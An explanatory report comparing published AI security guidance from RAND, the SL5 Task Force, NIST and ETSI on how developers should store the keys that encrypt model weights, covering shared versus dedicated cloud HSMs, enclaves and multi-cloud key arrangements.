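RAND, NIST, the European standards body ETSI and the nonprofit SL5 Task Force have all published guidance on protecting AI models or the computers that run them. None tells developers to buy a dedicated HSM from a cloud provider. RAND comes closest by advising against keeping keys on devices shared with other organizations, but using most "single-tenant" cloud HSMs would go against that advice too. To protect against the strongest attackers, RAND and the task force want keys held in the same protected hardware that runs the model. AI developers have published very little about where they keep their keys.

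### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by which attackers a developer at each level could probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table lists RAND's recommendations for keys.

| Level | Attackers | Recommendation on keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights with at least 128-bit strength; no advice on where to keep the key |
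| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Use at least 256-bit strength, require authentication to decrypt, and keep all keys in a key management system |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Keep keys off devices shared with less secure uses or with other organizations |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Generate the key that encrypts the weights inside an enclave and store it only there |
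| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Provide no way to recover a lost key |

RAND offers the levels as a way to judge how much protection a set of measures gives. It stresses that they are not a standard, so a developer's claim to have reached a level is a judgment rather than a certification.

Any shared key service is enough for Level 2. The software-only tier of Azure Key Vault also appears to be enough, because RAND's concern at this level is keeping keys out of plain text and other easily exploited forms.

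### Do dedicated cloud HSMs meet Level 3?

At Level 3, RAND recommends "dedicated devices for weights and weight security data", and gives encryption keys as an example of such data. It rules out devices "shared with other organizations, as is common in cloud providers".

Taken literally, this excludes AWS KMS and Google's multi-tenant Cloud HSM. Amazon's HSMs hold the domain key that decrypts every customer's wrapping key, so it is at least as critical as the wrapping keys. Amazon could object that its HSMs hold a customer's wrapping key for only a few milliseconds at a time, but that objection doesn't cover the domain key.

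RAND's wording also excludes most dedicated products. Azure Managed HSM and Google's single-tenant service give each customer partitions of HSMs rather than whole devices, and AWS CloudHSM and Azure Cloud HSM probably do the same. Only Google's Bare Metal HSM, or an HSM the developer runs outside the cloud, clearly gives one organization sole use of the device.

A looser reading is possible, because RAND may have been thinking of ordinary cloud servers, where one customer's software runs next to another's. A partition enforced by certified firmware separates customers much more strongly than that. But customers can't run software on the HSMs in AWS KMS either, so a reading that allows partitions might also allow the shared service. A developer that claims Level 3 should say which reading it used.

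RAND's advice on cloud networks is easy to confuse with the advice on devices. RAND recommends a network reserved for sensitive data, such as AWS GovCloud (Amazon's cloud for US government work), over standard AWS. But many organizations use GovCloud, and AWS KMS serves them from shared HSMs there too. A developer that moved its weights to GovCloud and kept using AWS KMS would follow the advice on networks but not the advice on devices.

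Another Level 3 measure, RAND's call for two independent layers of security, may be a better argument for a dedicated HSM. Each layer should hold even if the other fails completely. A developer might count storage permissions as one layer and encryption as the other, but in Amazon's and Google's shared services, one stolen administrator account could defeat both. A direct connection to CloudHSM uses separate logins, which makes the claim of independence more convincing. RAND calls for four layers at Level 4 and eight at Level 5.

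RAND also relies on limiting how fast data can leave. One of its Level 3 options lets researchers run any code on the weights if the output stays below, for example, 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying two terabytes would take about 570 years, but copying a 32-byte data key would take less than a third of a second. The limit therefore protects the weights only if researchers' code can't reach the data key, or if thieves can't get an encrypted copy of the files from somewhere else.

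### Keeping the key with the model

RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't provide the isolation it wants at Level 4, which includes at least a separate room for the developer's hardware. RAND also recommends enclaves "when available", on the condition that the enclave generates the key that encrypts the weights and never releases it. This would change the role of the HSM. The enclave would also have to run only audited, signed code that can't output the key or the weights.

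In the usual cloud design, a data key starts outside the enclave and enters it after an attestation check. RAND's version has no obvious place for a wrapping key in an outside HSM. Under that version, a fleet of 5,000 servers would need either a safe way for enclaves to pass the key to one another or a separately encrypted copy of the model for each server. For a two-terabyte model, those copies would total 10 petabytes. The published design closest to RAND's is probably the one from Pattern Labs and Anthropic that runs the key service inside the serving enclave.

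RAND adds that the enclave must resist physical attack and notes that GPU enclaves did not do so in 2024. The attacks on Intel and AMD servers disclosed in 2025 suggest that this is still hard to achieve.

RAND gives developers two ways to store weights at Level 5. One is a completely isolated network, with no more than 50 gigabytes allowed to leave each month. The other is a new kind of HSM built for machine learning, which would hold the whole model instead of just its key. The device could run and fine-tune the model, but its hardware would prevent even signed code from outputting the weights. RAND considers this HSM far more robust than its other proposals and expects all production systems at Level 5 to use it.

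RAND knew of no such device in 2024. Its specification calls for an enclosure that meets "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but that standard only goes up to Level 4.

RAND's Level 5 policy on lost keys conflicts with how most cloud products work. RAND wants no alternative route to a key, so if its owner loses it, the data are gone and no higher authority can restore access. Global Administrators in Azure Managed HSM and admins in CloudHSM can restore a user's lost access to a key. Google's single-tenant service is closer to RAND's policy because nobody can replace a lost quorum of control keys, but an administrator of the customer's Google account could still authorize a new user to unwrap data keys.

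### The SL5 Standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned RAND's top level into draft requirements for the SL5 Task Force. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their first draft, version 0.1, covers only the measures that take years to prepare, so that developers could reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

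Under the draft, a developer trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. A server on that network could not call AWS KMS, Azure Managed HSM or any other public cloud service. A developer that wanted an HSM would have to install one in its own guarded facilities, where no other customer would share it. The draft sets no rule on tenancy, but in practice any HSM would be dedicated.

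The systems that handle weights go into smaller isolated networks, each confined to one site. Thiergart and colleagues call these networks "Weight Enclaves", but they are sections of a data center and have little in common with processor enclaves.

The draft deals with keys in three main places:

- Two authorized people must approve sensitive operations, especially those that involve protected models or their keys. Developers can enforce this by splitting a secret between people or with software that waits for both approvals. They decide for themselves which operations count, so the draft doesn't settle whether an ordinary unwrap needs two people.
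- Each accelerator must have its own secure storage for keys, which the server around it can't read. Data stay encrypted until they reach the accelerator.
- Encryption devices on the links between sites must meet FIPS 140-3 Level 3. Each link needs at least two of them in a row, from different suppliers.

Thiergart and colleagues build on NIST's general catalog of security controls. The catalog has an entry for managing keys, but they add no requirements to it. They may add some later, since they intend to map their draft to a full government baseline.

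Current accelerators fall short of the second requirement. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on an enclave in the server's main processor to isolate their memory, and that chipmakers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. They urge AI companies to approach chipmakers while designs can still change, because new hardware features take years to develop.

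The isolated network is for development, training and internal use, so the draft doesn't explain how to manage keys for a model that customers reach over the internet. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more relevant to that case because it proposes Level 5 data centers for running trained models. The design uses data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. A single diode could not carry both an unwrap request and its reply, so a data center built this way would probably keep its keys inside as well.

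### NIST, ETSI and industry guidance

NIST has not yet given advice that would help a developer choose an HSM. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft from July, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) list model theft and leaks between customers among the main threats to AI data centers. They describe a "trust dilemma" among a model's users, its owner and the data center operator, none of whom can fully trust the others. Among other measures, they suggest enclaves that keep data from the operator, and security chips that protect keys and check software at startup. They do not discuss HSMs, key services or who should hold the key to the weights.

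The draft is intended as groundwork for later guidelines, and NIST accepted comments on it until September 25, 2026. The law firm Wiley notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the final version could be included in government procurement and other contracts. A requirement on keys could then become binding for some developers, but the draft contains no requirement on tenancy.

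ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) is more specific about customers who share a platform. It requires that no customer be able to reach another's content, and it recommends that each customer manage its own keys. AWS KMS seems to satisfy both, because customers create, share and delete their own wrapping keys, even though one domain key protects all of those keys. ETSI names an HSM only as one of several possible foundations for secure startup.

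ETSI also recommends support for tying decryption to particular accelerators. This is mainly for companies that install models on equipment at other people's sites and want to stop anyone from moving the models elsewhere. The same restriction would be awkward in a large data center, where hardware fails every day and sometimes every hour, according to Guo and Tomlinson. The developer would have to update its list of approved accelerators each time it replaced one.

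The clearest proposal to keep weight keys in HSMs comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. In a submission to the UK government on secure AI infrastructure, it suggested, as one approach among others, that the model's owner keep the keys in HSMs and release them only to enclaves that pass an attestation check. Leaving the keys with the owner fits an HSM that the owner controls better than a shared service, but the proposal's wording could cover either.

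### What have developers disclosed?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta do not appear to have said publicly which HSMs or key services protect their weights. They have some reason not to disclose this, since the information would be useful to an attacker, but without it outsiders can't check whether a developer follows RAND's advice on shared devices.

Anthropic's work with Pattern Labs is the most relevant technical material from the five developers, but it is a design and does not show what Anthropic uses for Claude. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, which it applies to models above a certain level of risk, aims to protect weights from most attackers. A developer could pursue that aim with either shared or dedicated HSMs.

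Microsoft uses Azure Managed HSM for its identity signing keys, so it trusts the product with very valuable keys, but it may protect model weights differently.

Thiergart and colleagues thank the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, among others, for their contributions. The acknowledgment doesn't imply that either person endorses the whole draft or that their employers will adopt it.

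Outside estimates give a rough idea of which security levels developers have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing Level 2 and moving to Level 3, with a few perhaps starting on Level 4, but noted that nobody states this publicly. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the SL5 Task Force, says that current best practice does not reach Level 5. In a later report on protecting research insights, RAND wrote that most frontier developers might already use the measures it recommends at the lower levels.

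If these estimates are right, most frontier developers probably encrypt their weights and keep the keys in a key management system. To move up to Level 3, a developer using a shared key service would have to decide how literally to take RAND's rule on devices.

Google DeepMind and Microsoft probably rely largely on in-house key systems, because their companies are cloud providers. The staff who operate those systems are colleagues, so a dedicated HSM would protect against an insider rather than an outside company. Meta needs to protect weight-encryption keys only for models it keeps closed, since weights that anyone can download need no secret key.

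### Keys in several clouds

Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models through all three clouds, so both probably keep weights in more than one, although a cloud provider could forward requests to servers elsewhere.

RAND's Level 3 advice recommends storing weights in a small number of centrally managed places, limiting the ability to make full copies to 20 people, and having several people, including a senior executive, approve each new copy. RAND doesn't define "small". A developer with two regions in each of three clouds would have six locations, not counting those it uses for training.

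The simplest arrangement is a separate wrapping key in each cloud. The developer must then maintain three sets of access rules and attestation conditions, each in a different format. When it withdraws a flawed version of its serving software, it must remove that version's measurements from all three sets.

The developer should also encrypt each cloud's copy of the weights under a different data key. Otherwise a thief could use a data key stolen from one cloud to decrypt files stolen from another.

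Every additional cloud gives a thief another chance. Suppose that each key service has a 1% chance in a year of a failure that lets a thief unwrap a data key. This figure is only for illustration. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one among *n* services is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

or about 3% for three clouds. Using HSMs from different makers doesn't reduce this, because the thief needs only one readable copy of the model. It does make it less likely that one flaw will force the developer to stop using every cloud at once.

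Thiergart and colleagues place their two suppliers' encryption devices in a row, so that an attacker has to defeat both. A developer could do something similar with its keys by wrapping the data key with one cloud's service and then wrapping the result with a second cloud's service. With the same illustrative figure, the chance that both fail in a year is 0.01% if the failures are independent. Pairing AWS KMS with a Google or Microsoft service would come closer to independence than pairing Google with Microsoft, because Google and Microsoft both use Marvell cards.

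Servers could then load the model only when both services were working. If AWS KMS and a two-region Managed HSM only just met their uptime guarantees, at least one of them could be down for about 58 minutes a year, compared with 5 minutes for AWS KMS alone. AWS KMS accepts attestation only from servers in Amazon's cloud, so a server elsewhere would need ordinary credentials for that part of the check.

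A developer could instead keep one HSM outside all the clouds and have each cloud's key service call it. The developer would then have one log and one place to cut off access, but an HSM failure could stop new servers in every cloud from loading the model. Microsoft's version of this arrangement is poorly suited to weights, so a developer that uses Azure would probably have to build its own connection.

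The developer can't make any of these choices if the cloud provider runs the model service itself and holds the wrapping key in its own account. A developer that licenses its model this way would need a contract that specifies who holds the key, what kind of HSM protects it and who can see the log of its use.
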